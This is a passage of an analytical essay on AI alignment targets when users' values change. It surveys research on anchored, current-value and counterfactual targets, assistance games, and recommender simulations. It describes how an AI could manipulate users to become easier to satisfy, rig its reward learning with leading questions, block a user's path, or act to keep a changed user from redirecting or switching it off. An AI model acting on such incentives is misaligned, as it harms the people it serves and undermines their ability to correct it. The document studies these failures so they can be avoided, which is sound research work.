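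Co-reasoning has a weakness when the AI is the source of the change. An adviser that moves the user a little at a time can easily pass a test that is strictest about sudden changes, and it would have helped supply the reason for each step. Lang recognises that users may trust the adviser too much, accept false claims about themselves, and then grow to fit them. His remedies are cautious defaults and letting users choose how strongly the adviser may influence them. He also points out that advertisers, friends and family already influence us. That is a fair answer for a product that people consult and can ignore, but it is less reassuring if the AI is much more persuasive than any friend and its score depends on the outcome.

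Lang also finds that the adviser cannot follow the user in everything. It needs some theory of what counts as a real change of values, and he considers letting each user choose that theory too. The user might then revise the theory, and the adviser would have to use the old theory to judge whether the revision was valid. Approving the revision would undermine the authority of the old theory, on which the approval was based. He concludes that developers have to settle the theory in advance, so it stays fixed even in an AI designed to change with its user.

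### Staying uncertain and continuing to learn

Some researchers would rather have the AI keep learning what the user wants than stop at a chosen date. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act in the same world and share the person's reward function. The person acts on it, while the AI has to infer it. The AI starts with a range of guesses, treats what the person does as evidence, and tries to earn as much of the person's reward as it can. Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, is the best-known advocate of this approach.

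The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to order Alice a takeaway. It estimates that she would value the meal at either +10 (60 per cent likely) or −20 (40 per cent likely).

- Ordering without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking first costs 1 point for the interruption, but she will say yes only if she wants the meal, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

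If the assistant were 99 per cent sure that Alice wanted the meal, ordering straight away would be worth 9.7 and asking only 8.9, so it would stop asking. An assistant that is very confident about Alice's values has little reason to listen to her. This is a good argument for keeping the AI uncertain, and defenders of a current-value target can add that the AI can never fully know a person's values if they may change.

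The standard assistance game assumes that the person's reward function stays fixed while the AI's estimate of it changes. When Alice asks for health food in January and fast food in June, the assistant treats both requests as evidence about a single set of values. It cannot plan to change those values, because its model does not include that possibility. If its soothing changes them anyway, it will wrongly conclude that Alice always cared more about comfort than about health.

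A designer could let the reward function drift and have the assistant give more weight to recent evidence. The game would then need a rule for which of Alice's values to use when scoring each moment, and uncertainty about her values does not provide one. If the game scores each moment by the values she holds at that moment, the assistant again has an incentive to influence her. If it scores every moment by her values on the first day, the target is anchored while the assistant keeps learning about it, which Kosoy's proposal already allows. An assistance game is a way of pursuing a target under uncertainty, so it is compatible with either rule.

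### Help with longer-term goals

An AI can serve the present user without always following their latest instruction. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harming them. The authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper is a research proposal and does not set company policy. They want users and communities to decide what a system aims at. A user may choose a system that simply follows instructions, or one that supports their long-term development or holds them to their ethics.

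They distinguish "consented guidance", in which the user authorises the system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. An assistant that refused Alice a burger on the day after her first request would be giving guidance she had consented to, but it would be imposing if it refused because its developer thought burgers were bad for her.

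The distinction is less clear after Alice withdraws the request. Her consent was real, and she gave it in order to bind herself later. But Laukkonen and colleagues also say that users must retain the capacity to decide what the system pursues, which suggests that Alice can take her authorisation back. A sensible compromise might let her set the terms when she first asks, for example that the assistant will honour a change of mind only after a week. This would protect her from a decision made on a bad evening without holding her to the old request for life.

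### The AI can move the target

Everything above about the present Alice's authority seems to apply equally to the Alice whose assistant soothed away her worries about her health.

Asking her whether she approves will not help. Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty for nudges, which steer people without forcing them by slightly changing how a choice is presented. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the people nudged consider it legitimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul objected that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, the person may approve of it afterwards only because their values have changed. Pettigrew accepts the challenge of finding a different test. The problem is larger for a current-value target, because the AI can gain by producing the approval.

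One repair is to score each moment by the user's values at that moment, but to allow only policies that let those values develop as they would have if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues include this among their eight rules. It removes the incentive to influence the user by definition, but in most of their examples the only optimal policy left is to do nothing. It would also forbid a tutor or a therapist from changing anyone's outlook for the better.

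Parfit's argument suggests another repair. At each decision, the assistant could score the whole future by the values Alice holds at that time, and if her values then change, it would use the new ones for the next decision. When it considers soothing her, she still cares about her health and would be horrified by a future in which she stops caring, so the assistant has no reason to soothe her. Bob's original values would rule out the conspiracy videos in the same way. If Alice changes her mind for reasons of her own, the assistant would follow her new values from then on.

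This version keeps much of what is attractive about a current-value target, but it has its own problems. An assistant that looks ahead will see that Alice would redirect it if her values changed. That may be a loss by the values it serves today, which would give it a reason to stop her from changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with regularly relearning a user's values: if the AI has kept the user's preferences from changing, it will just learn the same preferences again. The assistant could avoid this by ignoring that it will later serve Alice's changed values, but it would then make plans that it was going to abandon. It would also have no protection against influence that nobody intended. If its ordinary conversation made Alice slightly more complacent each month, it would adopt her more complacent values each time and measure the next month's change from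 there.

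## The case for the values the user would have reached without the AI

One way to stop this slippage is to compare Alice with the person she would have become without the assistant. That person would also change her mind over the years, but not because the assistant soothed her. An AI that took its target from her could follow the changes Alice would have made anyway, which it would miss with an anchored target. It would also gain nothing from changes it caused, whereas a current-value target would reward it for them.

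### Scoring by the life without the AI

Carroll and colleagues call the simplest version "natural shifts". The AI scores each step by the values the user would have held at that step under the inaction policy. Since it can't be sure what those values would have been, it weights each possibility by its probability:

score at step *t* = sum over all θ of P(user has θ at step *t* if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(what happens at step *t*)

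The events are the ones that really happen, but the person judging them is hypothetical.

Suppose Alice would score a burger at −10 while she puts her health first, but at +20 if she came to care more about enjoying her meals. If the assistant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would have made that change by June without it, ordering the burger is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, so the assistant refuses. At 40 per cent, ordering is worth +2, so the assistant places the order. With an anchored target, the burger would stay at −10 in both cases.

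Soothing Alice doesn't affect this calculation, because the chance that she would have changed without being soothed depends on Alice and her world as they were before the assistant's first action. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition: a way of learning a reward is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, so that the learner's actions can reveal it but not affect it.

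Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to get. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals an answer that was already settled. They also present a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the child could pursue whatever career the father would have recommended if asked, whether or not the child asks him.

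The drawback is that the AI needs to know a lot about how the user's life would have gone without it. A company could leave some users without the AI for a few weeks and see how they change, which would give it averages for people like Alice. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) requires something more specific. It deals with "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The AI calculates its reward as if the delicate part had developed under some default action, while everything else responds to what the AI actually does. It therefore has to combine Alice's real circumstances with the values she would have had in different ones. No experiment can measure this, except for effects over a single step, so the AI has to rely on a causal model of how she changes.

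Serving the values the user would have reached without the AI gets harder to justify with time. After twenty years, an Alice who never had an assistant might have a different career and a different family, and the AI would be serving values the real Alice had never held. If the target is anchored to her values from before the AI could influence her, the AI can at least point to a time when she held them.

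Someone also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. Researchers who study whether social media feeds amplify certain content have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines in use, including chronological posts, random recommendations, and no platform at all. A reader's politics could drift differently under each, so the choice of baseline partly determines which values the AI aims for.

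Even with a perfect forecast, the AI would know only how the user's values would have drifted, and that drift might be bad. Suppose Bob's brother-in-law would have talked him into believing conspiracy theories within a year. From then on, a natural-shift target scores the videos at +100, and the AI will show them to him. The AI also gets no credit for growth that the user could only have achieved with its help. If an AI tutor gets a bored student to love mathematics, it must still judge its lessons by the tastes the student would have had if he had stayed bored.

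The hypothetical user may also lack experience that the real one has. Readers, for example, lose trust in clickbait only after they have clicked on it. If the default is ordinary news, the hypothetical reader has never seen clickbait, so they still trust it and would click on it. The AI therefore keeps serving clickbait to a real reader who is sick of it.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an AI with no reason to change someone can still change them by accident. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it much. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be like this, but they have no way to prove that any system is stable.

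### Allowing no influence at all

The constrained objective, already familiar as a repair for the current-value target, is stricter. Its formula is:

maximise the sum of R_θₜ(what happens at step *t*), using only policies for which P(θ₀, θ₁, …) is the same as under inaction

This rule has two advantages over an anchored target. If Alice thinks for a year and decides that she would rather enjoy her meals, the AI follows her new preference. The AI also can't use Derek's youthful ambition as a reason to turn him into an unhappy poet, because that would change him. It still needs to know how the user would have developed, but only to check that it isn't interfering with that development.

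The rule often leaves the AI with no permitted action, because conversation usually changes people a little and the probabilities have to match exactly. A designer could tolerate small differences, but would then have to say how small, and small differences can add up over years of daily use.

The rule also has a gap, because it fixes how likely each course of development is overall but not which circumstances it goes with. A chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a White victory is one half either way, but after the reversal the agent can score by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

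The same thing could happen with a person's tastes. Suppose Ruth's employer is equally likely to send her to the coast or the mountains, and that if left alone she would come to prefer whichever place she wasn't in. An AI could instead make her prefer wherever she is sent. She would still have a one-half chance of preferring each place, so the AI would satisfy the constraint, and by Carroll and colleagues' definition it would not have influenced her. Ruth might be glad of the change, but the constraint was supposed to exclude influence, and the AI would have changed her preference in either case.

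### What the user would want after ideal reflection

Neither rule so far gives the AI any reason to help people reach better values than they would have drifted into. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, wanted to include that kind of growth. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He wrote it for humanity as a whole, with the AI acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Carroll and colleagues treat it as one case of a "privileged" reward, in which a single set of values θ* scores every step:

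maximise the sum of R_θ*(what happens at step *t*)

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A doesn't really help him. An anchored target can handle this case too, since Fred wanted the diamond all along.

Fred's earlier goals and his extrapolated volition differ more clearly when he decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. But suppose the AI can see that he really hates Steve, that he also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that if he hated Steve less he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition doesn't include the murder. An AI that had only Fred's earlier goals might not reach that conclusion, unless those goals already included becoming less hateful.

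Yudkowsky's best argument is about moral progress. Within living memory, Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and slavery once seemed normal to many people. He asks what we do now that will look just as barbaric in a few years. An AI that held an ordinary slave-owner's values fixed would have served him faithfully and preserved a great wrong. Letting his values drift might or might not have helped. Reflection seems more promising than drift because it at least aims to find mistakes.

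Someone still has to decide which kind of reflection counts, though. Yudkowsky extrapolates what Fred would want if his hatred diminished. One could instead extrapolate what Fred would want if he remembered more vividly every injury Steve had done. This Fred would also know more, and he might want even more strongly to kill Steve. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation should itself proceed as people would wish it to. But an AI already needs a procedure to work out what people would wish about the procedure. He accepts that the programmers must choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers.

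He does propose ways to limit the damage. He measures how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are ("spread"), how much they contradict each other ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain them to the person now ("distance"). As these measures increase, the AI should become reluctant to act on a positive wish much sooner than it stops heeding warnings. If our incomprehensibly distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. When the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer. These checks are sensible, but a confident extrapolation along the wrong path would pass them all.

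We also can't check the result by asking the person. Carroll and colleagues note that the ideal states of mind in such theories may be unreachable. The similar "ideal observer" that the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952, for example, had to be omniscient. The real Fred can say whether he finds the conclusion convincing, but his disagreement might only show that he hasn't reflected enough. Yudkowsky thinks that between friends, Fred's disagreement after hearing the argument should settle the matter, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. He doesn't think the same precautions suit an AI, so a great deal depends on the AI's reliability.

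If the AI extrapolates from Fred's present mind after years of influencing him, it can shape this target by shaping Fred. To prevent this, the designer would have to start the extrapolation from Fred as he was before the AI influenced him. A target based on ideal reflection therefore needs an anchor point, as does a natural-shift target, which starts from the user as they were before the AI acted.

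### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids having to pick the right values. The AI may follow a policy only if every set of values the user could come to hold rates it at least as highly as inaction:

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every reachable θ

The AI chooses a policy, among those that pass, that it can't improve for any possible self without making it worse for another. The AI never has to compare one self's points with another's, so no self can gain an advantage by having stronger feelings.

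In one example, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20, so they prefer to be left alone both before and after. The unanimity rule forbids influencing this person, but an AI with a current-value target will do it nine times in ten steps, because that totals 185 points and leaving them alone totals 50.

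The rule permits some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. Carroll and colleagues see the rule as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to think a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Their rule is stricter because it also takes into account the preferences of selves who never come to exist.

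The rule protects later selves, such as Derek the unhappy poet, better than an anchored target does. But one self's objection is enough to block a policy. The original Bob objects to every conspiracy video, so the AI can't show any. Diana's tired self likewise blocks the exercise nudges. The table gives the best policy under each rule in five of Carroll and colleagues' examples. The fifth person, Charlie, wants to drink more water, and the AI can push him to do it by making him anxious about dehydration.

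| Rule | Bob | Derek | Clickbait reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored target | do nothing | push him into poetry | show clickbait | do nothing | make him anxious |
| Natural shifts | do nothing | push him into poetry | show clickbait | do nothing | make him anxious |
| No influence allowed | do nothing | do nothing | show news (the default) | do nothing | do nothing |
| Unanimity | do nothing | do nothing | show news (the default) | do nothing | make him anxious |

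The first two rows match because none of these people's values would have changed much without the AI. A natural-shift target is worth the extra difficulty only when people's values would have changed substantially without the AI.

The veto probably becomes more restrictive as AI becomes more capable. Every possible self that some policy could produce can object, including selves whose values only a manipulative AI would have instilled. An AI that can persuade people of more things therefore adds possible selves who might object, even if it never persuades anyone. A designer could exclude selves who could only result from manipulation, but would then need to define manipulation.

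Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one less than he aims for. If the AI frightens him into aiming for three, he drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standards, but it is −5 by his new, anxious ones. The rule still permits this, because even the anxious Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one. Every possible Charlie prefers the result, but one could reasonably object to the AI frightening him to achieve it.

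### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann makes this kind of objection central to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023). She argues that values are malleable, that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. She concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. In her account, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, whatever one thinks of the resulting values.

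In each of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it, suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley keeps getting jazz videos from a recommender system and becomes obsessed. Ammann provisionally judges these changes by how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel passes this test, Elsa fails it, and Finley falls somewhere in between. He never went looking for jazz, and the recommender serves a company's interests, but he is much freer to stop than Elsa.

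This test and the inaction baseline can give different results. If Elsa would have joined the cult without any AI, a natural-shift target accepts her new love of jazz. If Daniel had asked an AI to guide his listening, the constrained rule would forbid the AI to help him. Ammann's test seems to get both cases right, because it depends on what was done to a person, regardless of who or what did it. It is less clear how to judge changes that people choose but can't stop halfway, such as becoming a parent. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good.

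Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and propose aligning the development of preferences itself. They describe several layers of preference, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values, all of which change as a person interacts with other people and with technology. They treat alignment as a control problem, in which designers regulate how an AI influences this development so that it stays coherent, well informed, open to the person's reflective endorsement and protected from manipulation.

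Their evidence also counts against using inaction as a neutral standard. Without the AI, schools, advertisers, friends and other software would still have shaped the user, some of them deliberately. Kanwal and Tran note that medicine already deals with this through rules on informed consent. These rules distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness, and they don't require anyone to work out what the patient would have wanted without any influence.

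A standard of this kind is not yet a target that an AI could optimise. If the AI were scored in the obvious way, by the user's new values after a legitimate change and by the old ones after an illegitimate change, it could gain by finding changes that pass the test and make the user easier to satisfy. For example, it might let Alice choose every step of her slide into complacency and offer her a chance to stop at each one, confident that she wouldn't take it.

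## Which incentives to influence the user remain

An AI with an anchored target gains nothing by making Alice complacent, no matter how many chances it gives her to stop it, because her complacent judgements never enter its score. But the present-day Alice can still affect that score in two ways. Her actions change the world, which the AI scores by her old values, and her words are evidence about what those values were. The AI might therefore influence her to change how she acts or what evidence she gives it.

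Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out what an agent could have a reason to influence. A diagram shows the agent's actions, its score and the relevant parts of the world, with an arrow wherever one thing may affect another. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its score. If every chain from that thing to the score passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain only by making it more informative, because its only use is to guide those actions. For an AI anchored to Alice's old values, the rules give these results:

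| What the AI might influence | Chain from its actions to its score | Possible reason to influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's values at the anchor point | none, since they lie in the past | none |
| Alice as she is now | action → Alice → events in the world → score | to make her act in ways her old values favour |
| Evidence about her old values | action → evidence → later action → score | to make the evidence more informative |

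A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another. It takes an example to show that an anchored AI can have a reason to change the living user.

### Changing the user to get what the past user wanted

Derek, the would-be poet, is an example of this. An AI that optimizes for his early ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points per step according to his new values. The AI's score does not include that loss.

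The AI changed Derek because he writes poems when he is motivated, and his old values reward that. It did not change the target. With a current-value target, which did so badly with Bob, the AI does not influence Derek. Carroll and colleagues label the anchored result undesirable, but they say readers may disagree with their labels.

The AI needs the change in Derek's motivation, but his unhappiness is only a by-product. If it could make him a contented poet instead, it would score the same. It therefore has no reason to avoid making him miserable, unless the ambitious Derek cared about that too.

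Bob's case is different if the anchor point falls after his conversion, perhaps because some other system had already shown him the videos. The converted Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them, so an AI anchored to him shows them at every step. Suppose Bob happens to recover his original outlook. He would now score the next video at −100, but its score under the target is +100, so the AI shows it and turns him back into a believer, as it will each time he recovers.

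Bob's return to conspiracy theories is a side effect rather than a means to anything, because this AI's target rewards the videos themselves, whatever he believes. Under Everitt and colleagues' rules, the AI has no reason to influence his beliefs, because no chain of arrows runs through them to the score. Carroll and colleagues' broader definition counts this as an influence incentive, because every best-scoring policy keeps him believing the theories.

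An anchored AI may also gain by stopping a user from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. A finished dish is worth 25 points. The person also gets up to one point for each onion or plate they deliver, depending on how much they like that job, and doing a job makes them like it more. At first they like only delivering plates. Then they wander into a far corner of the kitchen and notice that they could help the team by carrying an onion back with almost no extra effort. If they do, they will come to like both jobs equally and prefer to work in a way that involves delivering fewer plates. A robot that judges outcomes by their original preferences has an incentive to block their way to the pot.

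This is a thought experiment, but the same could apply wherever the user's behaviour affects whether the old goals are achieved. A user who has changed might stop helping with those goals, work against them, or switch the AI off. A more capable AI would need less help. It could water Ruth's tomatoes itself, whatever she now thought of gardening. But it would still need Derek to achieve a goal like his, and it would probably be better at persuading him.

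Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective could remove this incentive too, because it changes how the AI plans as well as how it scores. They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

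The designers could treat Derek's motivation in this way, as the part of the world that the AI must plan around. Encouraging him would then seem pointless, so the AI wouldn't do it. But it also wouldn't encourage him if he asked for encouragement and would have enjoyed being a poet. The method removes the AI's reason to push people by removing its reason to motivate them at all, which is a serious drawback for a coach or a teacher.

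### Influence the past user would have endorsed

A defender of anchored targets can reply that influence of this kind isn't manipulation. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy, and the AI is helping him pursue that goal, much as a friend might who had promised to keep him at his desk. Converting Bob for the sake of a current-value target was wrong because the AI gave him new goals, chosen for being easier to satisfy.

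This is a real difference, because an anchored AI gains only from changes that serve something the past user wanted. If the ambitious Derek also wanted the AI to stop once he came to hate that life, the AI would stop.

But Derek's ambition shows only that he wanted the result. The AI might motivate him by praising his drafts, by hiding his rejection letters, or by quietly ruining his chances of any other job. He could welcome the praise and be appalled by the rest. Carroll and colleagues accept that, in their model, a person's preferences about being influenced can show up only indirectly, in which policy scores best. They suggest letting a reward function also score the change from one set of values to another. Kosoy's utility functions score whole histories, so they can already account for a dislike of being tricked.

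The dislike would also have to be strong enough. Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each year as a poet at +10, each year without poetry at 0, and being tricked into it at −30. Over ten years, tricking him earns 100 − 30 = 70 points, so the AI tricks him if it has no better way to make him a poet. The benefit recurs every year and outweighs a one-off objection, as it did with the original Bob's objection to his first video. The result changes if Derek thinks the trick would spoil every year that followed, for example because a career he was tricked into isn't the one he wanted. Many people may feel this way, but the AI would have to know that they do.

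Under Kosoy's rule for inferring goals, each extra bit in the description of a goal halves its weight. If adding "and not through trickery" takes 15 bits, the longer goal outweighs the shorter one only if it makes Derek's behaviour more than 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times harder to match by luck. The AI considers his whole policy, including what he would do if he discovered a trick, so it should detect a dislike of trickery that would affect many of his decisions, but it could easily miss one that he felt strongly and would seldom act on.

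The reply also depends on what "endorse" means. An anchored AI always chooses the policy that it expects to score best by the past user's utility function. If endorsing a policy only means giving it a high score, then the past user endorses everything the AI does, as far as the AI can tell, and the reply provides no way to distinguish help from manipulation. A better test is whether the earlier Derek would have agreed to the plan if the AI had described it to him in full, including its methods. Under this test, the reply works for encouragement he would have agreed to, but not for methods he would have refused, even if they led to the life he wanted.

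### Tampering with the evidence

An anchored AI acts on an estimate of Ruth's old values, and some of the evidence for that estimate comes from Ruth as she is now. If the AI could push the estimate towards goals that are easier to achieve, it might appear to score higher without serving her any better. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the AI's choice of policy can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They prove that an uninfluenceable process, in which the AI can reveal the reward but not affect it, is never riggable. In such a process, the AI's beliefs about the reward function *R* follow this formula, where μ is a possible environment, including the user's past if the target is anchored:

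P(*R* | history) = sum over all μ of P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | history)

The proof relies on a basic fact about probability. Before someone looks at a piece of evidence, the average of the estimates they might hold afterwards equals their current estimate. So although they can expect to learn something, they can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction.

For example, suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that Ruth used to want a large garden or a small one, and a small one is easier to provide. If it asks a neutral question, she will describe her old wish correctly 90 per cent of the time. The AI's confidence in "small" will then rise to 90 per cent or fall to 10 per cent with equal probability, so the average stays at 50 per cent. If it asks a leading question, she will answer "small" 90 per cent of the time whatever she used to want. An AI that takes this into account learns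 nothing from her answer and stays at 50 per cent. But an AI that treats every answer as 90 per cent reliable can rig what it learns, because asking the leading question raises its average confidence in "small" to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent.

The AI therefore has to allow for the effect of its own behaviour on the evidence, even when the target is in the past. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to pursue the reward that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence that reward. If they instead tell it to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward. An anchored target resembles the first instruction, but only if the AI treats the paper in the envelope as a record of what somebody wrote. An AI that pursued whatever was written on the paper when it opened the envelope would have a reason to swap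 the paper.

They tested the difference in a small simulated grid, based on their example of a child asking its parents about a career. The agent can pick up money, worth 10 points if banking is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if medicine is. Each step costs 0.1. The right career is whatever the mother would say if asked. A "standard" agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and until then treats each career as having an even chance of being right. A "counterfactual" agent uses what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents 1,000 times in each setting, and the best policies earned the following by the mother's answer:

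| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first setting, the standard agent wastes steps asking the mother a question whose answer it could already predict. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking either. Its reward then remains an even mixture of the two careers, so it takes the money and credits itself with 4.9 points, although it has earned −0.1. In the last setting, it asks the father because he is nearer and credits itself with 5.2. An assistant with the same flaw might avoid asking its user a question because the likely answer would make its job harder.

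Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers have to settle in advance what counts as evidence and how the AI should interpret it. They would have to do this for an anchored target too, and a mistake could be hard to correct later.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result with their diagrams. They show that an agent of their hidden-reward design has only one reason to influence the data its user provides, which is to make them more informative, as long as three conditions hold:

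- the data affect the world only through what the agent does in response;
- the data tell the agent nothing about how the world works, only about the intended reward;
- the agent's reward does not depend directly on the data.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can to find out what to collect, if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. An agent that scored the future by its current settings, and foresaw that the user would change them, would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

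A letter in a drawer might satisfy all three conditions, but a living person doesn't satisfy the first. Talking to Ruth about her old ambitions may revive them or make her regret them, and she may then act differently. The AI could choose a question for its effect on her as well as for the answer. The guarantee about evidence doesn't cover that, and the AI would again be using her as a means.

The incentive to gather better evidence can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. An anchored AI would account for how much the past Ruth would have hated this. But it would still go ahead if it expected the information to add 100 points over the following years and thought she would have scored the interrogation at −20. Information is also likely to be worth most at the beginning, when the AI knows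 least about what she would have objected to.

The designers must also tell the AI how a person's words and actions relate to their values. Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI can't learn this relationship from the data alone, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers get the relationship wrong, the AI may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative. This mistake is easier to miss when the target is the user's past values, because the AI then has a legitimate reason to ignore much of what the user says now.

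### Experiments on training objectives

Some researchers have tested whether a system influences users less when its objective gives weight to the users' earlier values. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. At each step the recommender offered a selection of items, and the user picked one. Users valued an item more the better it matched their taste. Their tastes started near 130 degrees and drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to serve well. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those tastes.

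The researchers scored the chosen items by the user's tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They trained some recommenders on current tastes alone and others on the equally weighted sum of all three scores. Some recommenders planned ahead, while others looked only one step ahead. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated runs.

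| Training objective | Planning | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes only | one step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Current tastes only | ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three | one step | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| All three | ahead | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead for current tastes alone pleased its users most, but it did so by changing their tastes to ones that suited it. Judged by their original tastes, the value of what they chose was slightly negative. Adding the other two scores to the objective reversed this, but lowered the score by current tastes by about 30 per cent. Planning ahead served the original tastes better under the combined objective, whereas it made the manipulation worse when the objective was current tastes alone. Because the combined objective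 used three standards, the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a target based only on the original tastes.

A recommender scored partly by users' original tastes can gain by keeping those tastes from changing. The users chose the items themselves, and a user whose tastes had moved would pick things that their original self valued less. Keeping tastes fixed looks like good behaviour in this simulation because the alternative was manipulation, but the same incentive leads the soup-making robot to block its partner's way. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps tastes static, which is one reason they didn't use the original tastes alone.

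The researchers could look up their simulated users' true tastes, which nobody can do with real people. They therefore also trained a model to infer tastes from past choices, and used it to train new recommenders. Measured against the true tastes, the three scores now added up to 15.52 for the recommender trained on all three and 3.36 for the manipulative one, which was trained on current tastes alone. The learned model still ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the manipulative recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the real value. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by manipulating users, which may not be true in every real setting.

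Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a system has no incentive to influence people but still affects them. Their simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more loyal to the system, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever it showed them. A population of recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most successful ones replaced the least successful. This selection favoured recommenders that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable.

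To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. One version calculated the score as if users still had their initial preferences. Another used the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, and a third assumed a simple rule for how preferences develop. Across 100 repetitions, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The version based on random recommendations did marginally better than the others.

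None of them stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which makes them more interested in those topics whether or not the recommender gains by it. This effect follows from the rule that Farquhar and colleagues gave their simulated users, so we can't infer from it how much real readers would drift. But it shows that an anchored score can reduce influence without making a system safe. If ordinary recommendations gradually narrowed people's interests, the system would need another reason to avoid narrowing them.

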